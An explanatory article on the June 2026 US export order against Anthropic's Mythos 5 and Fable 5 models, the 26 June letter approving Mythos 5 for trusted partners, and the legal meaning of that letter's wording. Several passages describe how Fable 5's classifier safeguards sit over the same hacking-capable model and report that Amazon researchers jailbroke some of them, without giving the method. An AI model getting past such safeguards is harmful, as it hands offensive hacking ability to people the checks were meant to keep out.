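# The June 2026 US approval of Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners

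## The two models and the order that took them offline

On 26 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, wrote to the AI company Anthropic that it could again supply its model Claude Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Mythos 5 is a large language model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Two weeks earlier, on 12 June, Lutnick had ordered Anthropic not to give foreigners access to Mythos 5, or to its public counterpart Claude Fable 5, without a government licence. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, called the order the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day.

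On 26 June, the Commerce Department approved Mythos 5 only for organisations named in an attached list, Annex A, and left Fable 5 under restriction. The department did not publish the list with its decision, and the public knows the approval letter's wording from journalists who saw copies, including Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Four days later, the department dropped its controls on both models.

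### One model in two versions

Anthropic released the two models together on 9 June. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards. They differ in the checks around that model and in who may use them.

Fable 5 is the public version. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen requests for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in the rest.

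Mythos 5 comes without the cybersecurity block. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, at the same price as Fable 5. The company gave the two versions separate names because their safeguards differ. "Fable" comes from the Latin *fabula*, "a thing told", which is related to the Greek *mythos*.

Because the two models share a core, only Fable 5's safeguards keep the general public from using the hacking skills of Mythos 5. A jailbreak, which is a prompting trick that gets past those safeguards, brings a user closer to having the restricted model. Anthropic wrote at launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak, but aimed to make broad ones slow and expensive enough that it could catch them in time.

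### Why defenders and attackers want the same tool

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Defenders and attackers search for vulnerabilities in the same way, though defenders want to repair them and attackers want to use them to get in. Defenders often write exploits too, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. A request to find the bugs in a piece of code may therefore look the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it.

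Anthropic gave examples in April, when it announced *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview, the earlier version of the model, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. An attacker could have used it to crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who fixed them. A criminal group that ran the same search first could have used them in attacks.

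Flaws take longer to fix than to find, which makes the problem worse. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, estimated that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had so far patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The argument for giving defenders access first was that, until a patch reaches users, anyone with a comparable model can find and exploit the same flaw.

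Most of these numbers are Anthropic's own, and the model tended to overrate the severity of the flaws it found. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. The gain was still large. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with an older Claude model.

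### How Project Glasswing grew

Anthropic started the programme on 7 April. The announcement named twelve participants: Anthropic; the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

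The large expansion came on 2 June, when Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and noted that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

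Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the *Washington Post*, reported that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Together, these come to roughly 160, close enough to Anthropic's "approximately 150" that both totals probably refer to the same expansion. Anthropic lost some of the security agencies' trust over the late additions, which included a foreign telecoms company that officials suspected of Chinese ties.

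The figure of 200 organisations dates from a week before Mythos 5 existed, so it refers to those with access to Mythos Preview. On 9 June Anthropic invited them to upgrade, and they had three days to do so.

### What the June 12 order required

The order came as a letter from Lutnick to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for a breach. He did not explain what danger the order was meant to address. He based it on the export-control rules, but lawyers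 have disputed whether those rules fit an online AI service.

Three terms in those rules decide what the order meant in practice.

An **export licence** is the government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. For example, if the rules control an infrared camera for China, its American maker has to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, before shipping one to Shanghai. An individually validated licence is granted for a particular application, unlike a standing permission that any exporter can use.

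The Export Control Reform Act, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, defines a **foreign person** as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also covers companies and other organizations from outside the United States. A French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa is a foreign person, but a French colleague with a green card is not. Some early reports slightly overstated the restriction by saying the order limited the models to US citizens.

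A **deemed export** is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). The law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the example of an American laboratory sharing infrared camera technology with a Chinese national on its premises, which the rules may treat as a transfer to China.

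According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an employer usually needs a licence to share technology with a foreign national only if sending it to that person's home country would require one. A British researcher may therefore see things without a licence that an Iranian researcher may not. Lutnick's order removed that distinction by requiring a licence for every destination, so Canadian, Japanese and Chinese users were all treated alike, and all that mattered was whether a user was a foreign person.

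### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A billing address does not show a user's nationality. The Glasswing partners had a similar difficulty, since an American bank may well have foreign nationals on its security team. The order even applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, as the company noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) on the evening of 12 June. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

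The written order did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but officials had asked for something close to that earlier in the day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, based on a source at the company, that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a threat to national security. An administration official confirmed to Axios that colleagues had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw its latest model. The letter followed at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. Whether the shutdown was the government's act or the company's choice depends on how much weight one gives the call. Under the order alone, Anthropic could have kept serving verified Americans if it had had the means to do so that evening.

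Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Commerce Department had imposed the controls without an interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### Two accounts of the trigger

With no reason in the letter, outsiders have had to rely on officials, on Anthropic and on unnamed sources, and these do not agree.

Most reports attribute the order to a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Anthropic also says the Amazon report led to the order, but disputes that the finding was serious. David Sacks, an adviser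 to President Trump, gave a harsher account on X, saying that the government had passed on the warning and Amodei had refused to fix the problem.

In the other account, the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, attributed this to one person familiar with the matter. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Two weeks later, the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) gave the Chinese access as the reason for the order, without naming a source.

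The evidence for the jailbreak is much better. It comes from both sides of the dispute, and one of the people vouching for it did so in public. But a jailbreak of Fable 5 does not fully explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already lifted that model's cybersecurity safeguards for its partners, leaving few safeguards to bypass. Unease about who those partners were would explain it. So would a third motive, reported in Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. An official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Albergotti's source said "partly", and nothing in the record rules out a combination of motives.

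### From shutdown to return

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington within two days of the order and met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Herrera and Nolan reported an impasse by 16 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, later took part in talks with Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei's lower profile had helped reduce friction. The dates below come from Anthropic.

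| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick's order arrives; Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

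Some Glasswing partners did not regain their earlier access when the controls ended. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the programme's other members, in the US and abroad.

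## What the letter of 26 June permitted

Lutnick's letter of 26 June lifted the licence requirement only for Mythos 5, and only for the organisations in Annex A, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The rest of the 12 June order stayed in force. Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, whereas the order had gone to Amodei.

### How the text became known

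No news organisation appears to have published the full letter, and according to Just Security, the government does not publish letters of this type. The 12 June order is easier to study because, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

At least eight news organisations saw the text of the June 26 letter and reported on it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) came first, at 6:30 that evening, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quoted the most. Bloomberg and the Washington Examiner each quoted additional wording. Ruwitch, in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model*, summarised a copy for NPR, and The Verge's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 is back* quoted a few words from another copy. Reuters also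 saw the letter, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). So did the *Wall Street Journal*, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Administration Lifts Some Limits on Anthropic's AI Models*.

| Passage | Outlets that quote it |
|---|---|
| "Significant progress" | Axios, Semafor, Washington Examiner, Wingrove and Metz |
| Anthropic's commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" | Axios, Semafor, Washington Examiner |
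| Evaluation of "diversion risks" | Axios |
| "Appropriate safeguards are in place" | Semafor, Washington Examiner |
| End of the licence requirement for three groups | Axios, Semafor |
| Right to change the list "at any time" | Axios |
| Right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements | Axios, Washington Examiner |
| Other requirements "remain in effect until further notice" | Washington Examiner |

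Where several outlets quote the same sentence, their wording matches, so the quotations of the central clauses are probably reliable. Only one outlet quotes each of the phrases about diversion risks, changing the list and the remaining requirements. The letter may also contain definitions or conditions that nobody has quoted, so arguments based on the published words are stronger than those based on apparent omissions.

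### What Lutnick found

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government on risks "associated with the Covered Models" and that these efforts had "yielded significant progress". "Covered Models" is the letter's term for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so the progress concerned both.

Wingrove and Metz open their report by saying that Anthropic had resolved the administration's concerns, but the sentences they quote describe only progress. Their sources told them that officials had agreed to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with the government's security concerns. Lutnick kept most of the restrictions on 26 June, which suggests that he thought some of those concerns remained.

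Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Axios reported that he did not elaborate. In the quoted sentences, he mentioned both this commitment and the approval but did not expressly make either conditional on the other.

Lutnick then turned to diversion, the export-control term for a controlled item reaching a user or a use that the rules are meant to prevent. A machine tool is diverted, for example, if the civilian factory that bought it passes it to a weapons plant. In the June 12 order, he had warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Two weeks later, after the Commerce Department had evaluated the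 diversion risks again, he determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5.

Lutnick judged only that the safeguards were appropriate for one model used by particular organisations, and the risk he had to weigh was that others would gain access to it. He did not certify that Mythos 5 resists jailbreaks, that its answers are reliable or that it would be safe to sell to everyone. The quoted passages do not describe the safeguards. Axios wrote that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns, as did Wingrove and Metz.

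Lutnick approved the version without the cybersecurity block and held back the version that had one. That choice makes more sense if the main worry was diversion, because the government could examine a list of named organisations in advance, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable 5 and try to jailbreak it. Wingrove and Metz similarly concluded that officials were still wary of making the underlying technology broadly available, even with Anthropic's limits on it. Lutnick did not explain the difference in the passages that reporters quoted.

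### The licence clause

The letter's legal effect comes from Lutnick's statement that "a license will no longer be required" for certain transfers of Mythos 5. He listed the types of transfer and then the people who could receive the model.

The types of transfer come from the June 12 order. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* shows where each appears in the Export Administration Regulations. An export sends the model out of the United States. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it between holders within one foreign country. Lutnick added deemed exports and their equivalent abroad, deemed reexports, such as a release in London to an engineer from India.

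Anthropic's customers use Mythos 5 over the internet while the model stays on the company's servers, so lawyers dispute whether any of these terms fits. Lutnick wrote both letters on the assumption that they do, which meant he needed the whole list. If he had exempted only exports, a listed bank could have used the model in its Paris branch but could not have let a French engineer on a work visa use it in New York. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that if access by a foreign national counts as a deemed export, a transfer can occur even when the model and the user are both in the United States, and the clause explicitly addresses that possibility.

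Three groups could now receive Mythos 5 without a licence:

- the entities in Annex A
- "their foreign national employees"
- Anthropic's own foreign national employees

For an American bank, the exemption for employees mattered more than the exemption for the bank itself. A company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person, and the June 12 order did not require a licence to serve it there. But some of the bank's security engineers were foreign or worked abroad, and Anthropic could not tell which ones. Lutnick exempted the bank and its foreign staff together, so Anthropic only had to establish that a user worked for a listed organisation.

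The quoted clause also makes no exception for any nationality. The order was based on the danger of military intelligence in China, Russia and similar countries, yet under this wording a listed company's Chinese employees, like its Canadian ones, needed no licence. The government was apparently relying on the employer to control access. Annex A, or an unquoted part of the letter, may set limits for particular nationalities, but no report mentions any.

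### An exemption from a licence requirement

Most export controls rely on public lists of goods and destinations. The June 12 order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS confidentially tells one company in writing that it now needs a licence for a transaction it could previously carry out freely. These letters usually target a particular customer. Just Security describes letters that require licences for dealings with specific parties who may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. By contrast, Lutnick's two letters together required a licence for every foreign person in the world except those connected with the organisations he had named.

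After the order, Anthropic could apply for a licence through SNAP-R, the BIS online portal, citing the "is informed" letter in its application, as HEAL Security explains. It could also try to persuade the government to change the requirement, which was to last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. The talks in Washington produced such a letter. The Verge quotes it as announcing a "revision to the license" requirement, and *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes Lutnick as "exempting" the partners and the foreign employees.

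The exemption removed the licence requirement for supplying the listed users, whereas a licence would have authorised transactions that were still subject to it. Anthropic therefore did not have to apply for each partner or wait for BIS to rule on each application. The exemption did not cover anyone outside the list. If Anthropic had let an unlisted foreign company use Mythos 5 on 27 June, it would have risked the same criminal and civil penalties as on 13 June.

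Because the order remained in force, Semafor's statement that the government "lifted its block" on Mythos 5 is too broad. Ruwitch more accurately describes a partial lifting. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an entry in a database of trade measures, dates the revocation to 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as writing that day that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn".

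Lutnick's exemption allowed Anthropic to supply the listed organisations, but no quoted passage of the letter required the company to do so or gave a listed bank the right to demand access. Anthropic still had to set up each account, and its spokesperson told Axios that it was working to do that "as quickly as possible".

### What the government could still change

Lutnick kept the power to change the list of entities "at any time" and to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements for both models if circumstances changed, according to Axios.

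The power to change the list has no stated condition, so Lutnick could have added a hospital group or removed a telecoms company without citing any new event. The power to adjust the licence requirements depends on a relevant change of circumstances, but this is a weak condition because the quoted text doesn't define such a change or let anyone but Lutnick decide whether one has occurred. "Adjust" covers both tightening and loosening, so he could have restored the requirement for everyone on the list or relaxed it for Fable 5.

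No report mentions a notice period, a hearing or an appeal. In an August letter published on Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's website (U.S. Senate, 2026), five senators asked the administration for its criteria for "imposing, narrowing, or lifting" restrictions on AI models, and how an affected company could present technical evidence or seek reconsideration. Their questions imply that Congress had not seen such rules either. Lutnick kept a similar power in his June 30 letter and added Anthropic's failure to "adhere to its commitments" as a ground for acting, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

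The power to change the list was the more immediate threat to partners. A bank that had built Mythos 5 into its security work could lose access through a decision about the bank, Anthropic or the model. Lutnick had addressed the letter to Anthropic, so the bank might have learned of its removal only from Anthropic.

Semafor called the letter "silent" on Fable 5 and the Washington Examiner found no mention of the model, while Axios and Bloomberg reported that the restrictions on it had not changed. These accounts are consistent. Lutnick apparently did not name Fable 5, but he referred to it through the term "Covered Models" when he wrote about progress, Anthropic's commitment and his power to adjust the requirements. The sentence that removed the licence requirement names only "the Claude Mythos 5 Model", so Fable 5 remained under the June 12 order. The remark that other requirements "remain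 in effect until further notice" probably refers to Fable 5 as well as to unlisted users of Mythos 5, but the Examiner quotes only the end of that sentence, so its exact subject is uncertain.

### How the wording applies to particular users

Before 26 June, Anthropic needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a German engineer working in New York on a temporary work visa, because the engineer is a foreign person. If the engineer worked for an American bank listed in Annex A, the quoted clause removed that requirement, since it covers foreign national employees of Annex A entities. The same would hold if the bank posted the engineer to Frankfurt, because Lutnick exempted exports as well as deemed exports and the clause does not confine employees to the United States. For another four days, the engineer still could not lawfully use Fable 5 in either city, although it had more safeguards than Mythos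 5 and was meant for the public.

Whether the exemption covered the bank's London subsidiary has to be inferred, and it depends on how Annex A identifies the bank. A subsidiary is a separate company, and Harvard Law Review explains that one incorporated in Britain counts as a foreign person. If Annex A names the subsidiary, the exemption covers it. If it names only the American parent, the subsidiary was probably still subject to the licence requirement, because Lutnick exempted "entities identified in Annex A" and the quoted clause does not extend to their affiliates. Anthropic's public statement, as quoted by DW, also suggests that the subsidiary was not covered, because it said that the government had approved "a set of US organizations".

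Access would then depend on which of the bank's companies employed a person. If two British engineers worked side by side in London, one employed by the parent and the other by the subsidiary, only the first could use Mythos 5 under the quoted wording. Staff at a London branch would be more likely to qualify than staff at a subsidiary, since a branch is ordinarily part of the same company as the parent. A cautious compliance officer would have asked the Commerce Department before relying on either conclusion.

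Many organisations hire outside contractors to test their security, and some of those contractors may be foreign. Lutnick exempted "employees", a word that does not ordinarily include independent contractors, so a foreign contractor working for a listed bank probably still needed a licence. This is again an inference, because the letter may define "employees" more widely in a passage that reporters did not quote. On the reported wording, the foreign-person rule did not cover an American citizen working as a contractor in the United States, and a foreign employee of a security firm listed in Annex A could rely on that firm's exemption.

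A listed security firm could probably also use Mythos 5 to examine a foreign client's software and send the client a report without a licence. According to Harvard Law Review, the June 12 order applied to the models themselves and did not refer to their individual outputs. The freedom to send the report is an inference from that omission. The prohibition on giving the client a login follows fairly directly from the quoted text, because the client would then be using the model.

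The letter also permitted access for an Anthropic researcher on a work visa. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign national employees separately, so the company did not have to appear in Annex A for them to benefit. The exemption mattered to Anthropic because the order had shut its foreign staff out of its own strongest models. Their legal position also differs from a customer's because some researchers work directly with a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it function. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology, even if ordinary use of the model is not.

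The exemption again covered only Mythos 5. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, so a foreign researcher could work on that model as Mythos 5 and still need a licence for Fable 5. Someone formally employed by a foreign subsidiary of Anthropic would raise the same difficulty as the bank's staff in London.

Under the quoted text, Anthropic did not need a licence, either before 26 June or after, to give Mythos 5 to an unlisted water company incorporated in Ohio whose employees are all American citizens working in the state. The June 12 order covered foreign destinations and foreign persons, so its licence requirement did not apply to this company and no exemption was needed. The order's reference to in-country transfers does not cover Ohio either, because under the regulations an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country.

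In practice, an organization that had not been approved could not get the model. Axios reported that export controls stayed in place "for all organizations not explicitly approved", which is a more accurate description of what happened than of the law. NPR's broadcast with Ruwitch also said the government kept control over which companies had access.

Part of the explanation is the risk to Anthropic. It had cut off all customers "to ensure compliance", according to the statement LBC carried, and the five senators later accepted that the order had forced it to. Even the Ohio company might hire a Canadian, or one of its engineers might log in from Toronto while travelling, and either could put Anthropic in breach. But this risk explains less after two weeks, which was long enough to check a small firm's staff by hand, block foreign connections and obtain a written undertaking.

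Anthropic's wording suggests that it regarded the list as the limit of what it could do. It said that Mythos 5 "can be redeployed" to certain US organisations, and it referred to "the approved set of providers". It would have had no reason to describe American organisations this way if it needed permission only for foreigners. The published passages of the letter do not show whether Anthropic had reached an understanding with officials during the talks or had decided not to test the limits of the order while it was trying to get Fable 5 back.

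The company in Ohio may also never have had access to Mythos 5. The model was never on open sale, and Anthropic was free to refuse any organisation outside Project Glasswing. The organisations that lost access were American members of the programme that were not listed in Annex A. They had been able to use Mythos 5 until 12 June, and nothing in the quoted text of either letter prohibited Anthropic from supplying their American staff in the United States.

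## Who counted as a trusted partner

Under the wording that reporters have published, a trusted partner was any organisation named in Annex A. That wording includes no criteria for getting on the list.

### A list in place of a test

Lutnick could have written a test instead of a list. For example, he could have exempted every American company that runs part of the power grid and meets a certain security standard. A utility in Georgia could then have checked the rule and told Anthropic that it qualified. Under the list, the utility could only find out whether officials had included it. If they had not, it had no published standard to work towards and no obvious way to argue that they had made a mistake.

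Officials may have applied criteria in private, but the day after the letter, the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations or on what grounds, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick for his criteria for restoring access, according to their press release, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*. Anthropic had its own security requirements for members of Project Glasswing, but no public evidence shows that the Commerce Department adopted them.

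The government had not released the list by September. On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that often sues for government records, asked federal agencies for documents on their oversight of AI models. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) describes the 26 June partners as "undisclosed". The agencies produced nothing, and on 1 September the group sued four of them. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that neither the partners' identities nor the criteria for choosing them had become public. Annex A may stay secret even if the group wins, because the six items in its request to the Commerce Department concern later programmes and none mentions the 26 June letter.

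### How many organisations, and of what kind

Semafor and the Washington Examiner both reported that the letter covered more than 100 US institutions, which Semafor said included major companies and government agencies. A source told Reuters, in a story carried by Hiru News, that there were more than 100, including many Fortune 500 companies. The *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised by GigaLaw, wrote of "dozens of companies and partners trusted by the government".

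The best estimate is a little over 100 trusted partners. More outlets support the higher figure than the *Journal*'s "dozens," though they may have relied on the same official or the same copy of the letter. "Dozens" usually suggests fewer than 100, and the *Journal* had seen the letter, so its figure deserves some weight. It may have counted only companies, or counted a corporate group once where others counted each subsidiary.

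Anthropic did not say how many partners there were. In its statement to Wingrove and Metz, it called the recipients "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". In the version that Reuters quoted, it described them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

All these descriptions can fit the same list. A large bank, for example, is a Fortune 500 company, part of the country's critical infrastructure and an employer of cyber defenders. But none of the descriptions determines who was approved, because each also fits many organisations that were not. Critical infrastructure is an especially broad category, and President Trump's executive order of 2 June included rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of its operators. The country has thousands of these, and no report says whether any of them was on the list.

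The government agencies listed in Annex A had little need for an exemption from a rule about foreign persons, because a federal agency is not a foreign person and employs few foreign nationals. If Semafor's description is right, officials were using the annex to record who could have the model at all, which went beyond its purpose under the licence clause.

### The overlap with Project Glasswing

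Reuters' source said that many of the approved companies belonged to Project Glasswing, so some may not have. However, Anthropic said that it was working to "restore their access", which suggests that the approved organisations had used the model before. That wording may have been imprecise, and some organisations, such as the agencies, could have had access under a separate arrangement.

The size of the programme is also uncertain. Reuters put it at about 100 members, while Wingrove and Metz reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos in early June. Anthropic's announcements of its founding members and its June expansion support the higher number. If the programme had 200 members and the list a little over 100 names, the list must have omitted nearly half the members even if every name on it came from Glasswing, and a larger share if some names came from elsewhere.

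However, those members had not necessarily lost Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it had originally released the model to only "a small number" of Glasswing partners, so some of the 200 may never have switched from Mythos Preview.

On that date Anthropic was still seeking access for both American and foreign members, so the list had left out some of each.

The reports by Wingrove and Metz, Semafor, Axios and Reuters do not place Apple, Google, Microsoft or any other large Glasswing member on Annex A, though it would be surprising if all of them were missing. It would be a mistake to treat the list of 111 organisations that Anthropic had earlier shown to officials as a draft of Annex A, even though the totals are similar. Many of those organisations were overseas, whereas Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that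 everyone approved on 26 June was American.

Anthropic had also withheld names. In April it announced only 12 of the organisations with access to Mythos, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). A company may not want attackers to know that it is searching its own systems for flaws. In June, though, a government department was deciding which organisations qualified.

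### The executive order's version of a trusted partner

Trump used the phrase "trusted partners" before Lutnick did, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He signed the order ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. In the order, trusted partners are organisations that get a powerful model before its wider release so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

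The order applies to a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the government sets through classified tests. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the tests and to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. The agencies had five weeks left when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June.

| Step in the executive order | What is known about Mythos 5 on 26 June |
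|---|---|
| Agencies develop a classified test and set the threshold | Not due until 1 August |
| The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model passes it | No report of a decision |
| The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Partners had received the model on 9 June; any earlier government access is unclear |
| The developer and the government select trusted partners together | Lutnick issued a list after talks with Anthropic; who proposed or rejected names is unknown |

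Lutnick used "Covered Models" only for the two models under his own June 12 order, so the phrase does not mean that Mythos 5 had received the formal designation. Given its abilities, Mythos 5 might well have passed the threshold, but the NSA's director could not have applied the test because it did not yet exist.

It is harder to tell whether the government had early access. Anthropic released Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order, so a full 30 days of access would have had to start in May, before the order existed. But the order allows "up to" 30 days, so a shorter period would have been enough. In its 30 June post, Anthropic mentioned almost two years of work with the government on testing models before release and promised to expand early access, but it gave no dates for Mythos 5. Officials may have seen the model before 9 June, though they could not have done so under the framework.

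Joint selection is the step closest to what happened. Anthropic and the Commerce Department had been negotiating daily, and the number of Glasswing members on the list suggests that officials worked from the company's existing customers. But Lutnick alone kept the power to change the list, while under the order developers would "collaborate with the Federal Government" to choose partners. Protect Democracy says in its complaint that government agencies designated the partners, but this is the plaintiff's account and does not rule out suggestions from Anthropic.

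The Commerce Department also played a much larger role in June than the order gives it. Trump made the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security responsible for the framework and required them to consult the Commerce Secretary, among others. But Lutnick approved the partners for Mythos 5 himself, under export-control powers that the order does not mention. He used the order's vocabulary for a different procedure. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the decision was "a practical interim step".

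The finished framework has not made the selection of partners easier to examine. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, a White House official said on 3 August that the administration had completed the framework on time but declined to reveal its contents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September.

### Foreign partners and the European Union

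The order of 2 June does not explicitly require trusted partners to be American. Annex A apparently listed no foreign organisations, although Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries by then. Foreign nationals could therefore use Mythos 5 only as employees of a listed organisation or of Anthropic.

Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later because of the June 12 order. Yet *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Reuters, 2026) described the EU on June 16 as still seeking access so that it could study the model's security implications. The two reports could both be right if the EU had not yet received the access it was offered, or if it was trying to regain access it had just lost. Reuters added that no European bank had received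 Mythos, even though experts feared that the model could speed up attacks on banks.

The letter of 26 June did not give the EU access. Semafor wrote that foreign governments and companies still did not know when they would get access, and that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. After Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, Chatham House assumed that the EU would regain access, but Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its international partners.

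Chatham House argued that excluding allies and foreign AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would not make the United States better prepared for a crisis. An attack that starts in a European bank could spread through the financial system to American ones. The argument for excluding them is that each additional organisation could leak access, and American officials have less power to inspect or punish a foreign company. A dispute over a South Korean member of Glasswing suggests that American officials took that risk seriously.

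### SK Telecom and the suspicion of Chinese ties

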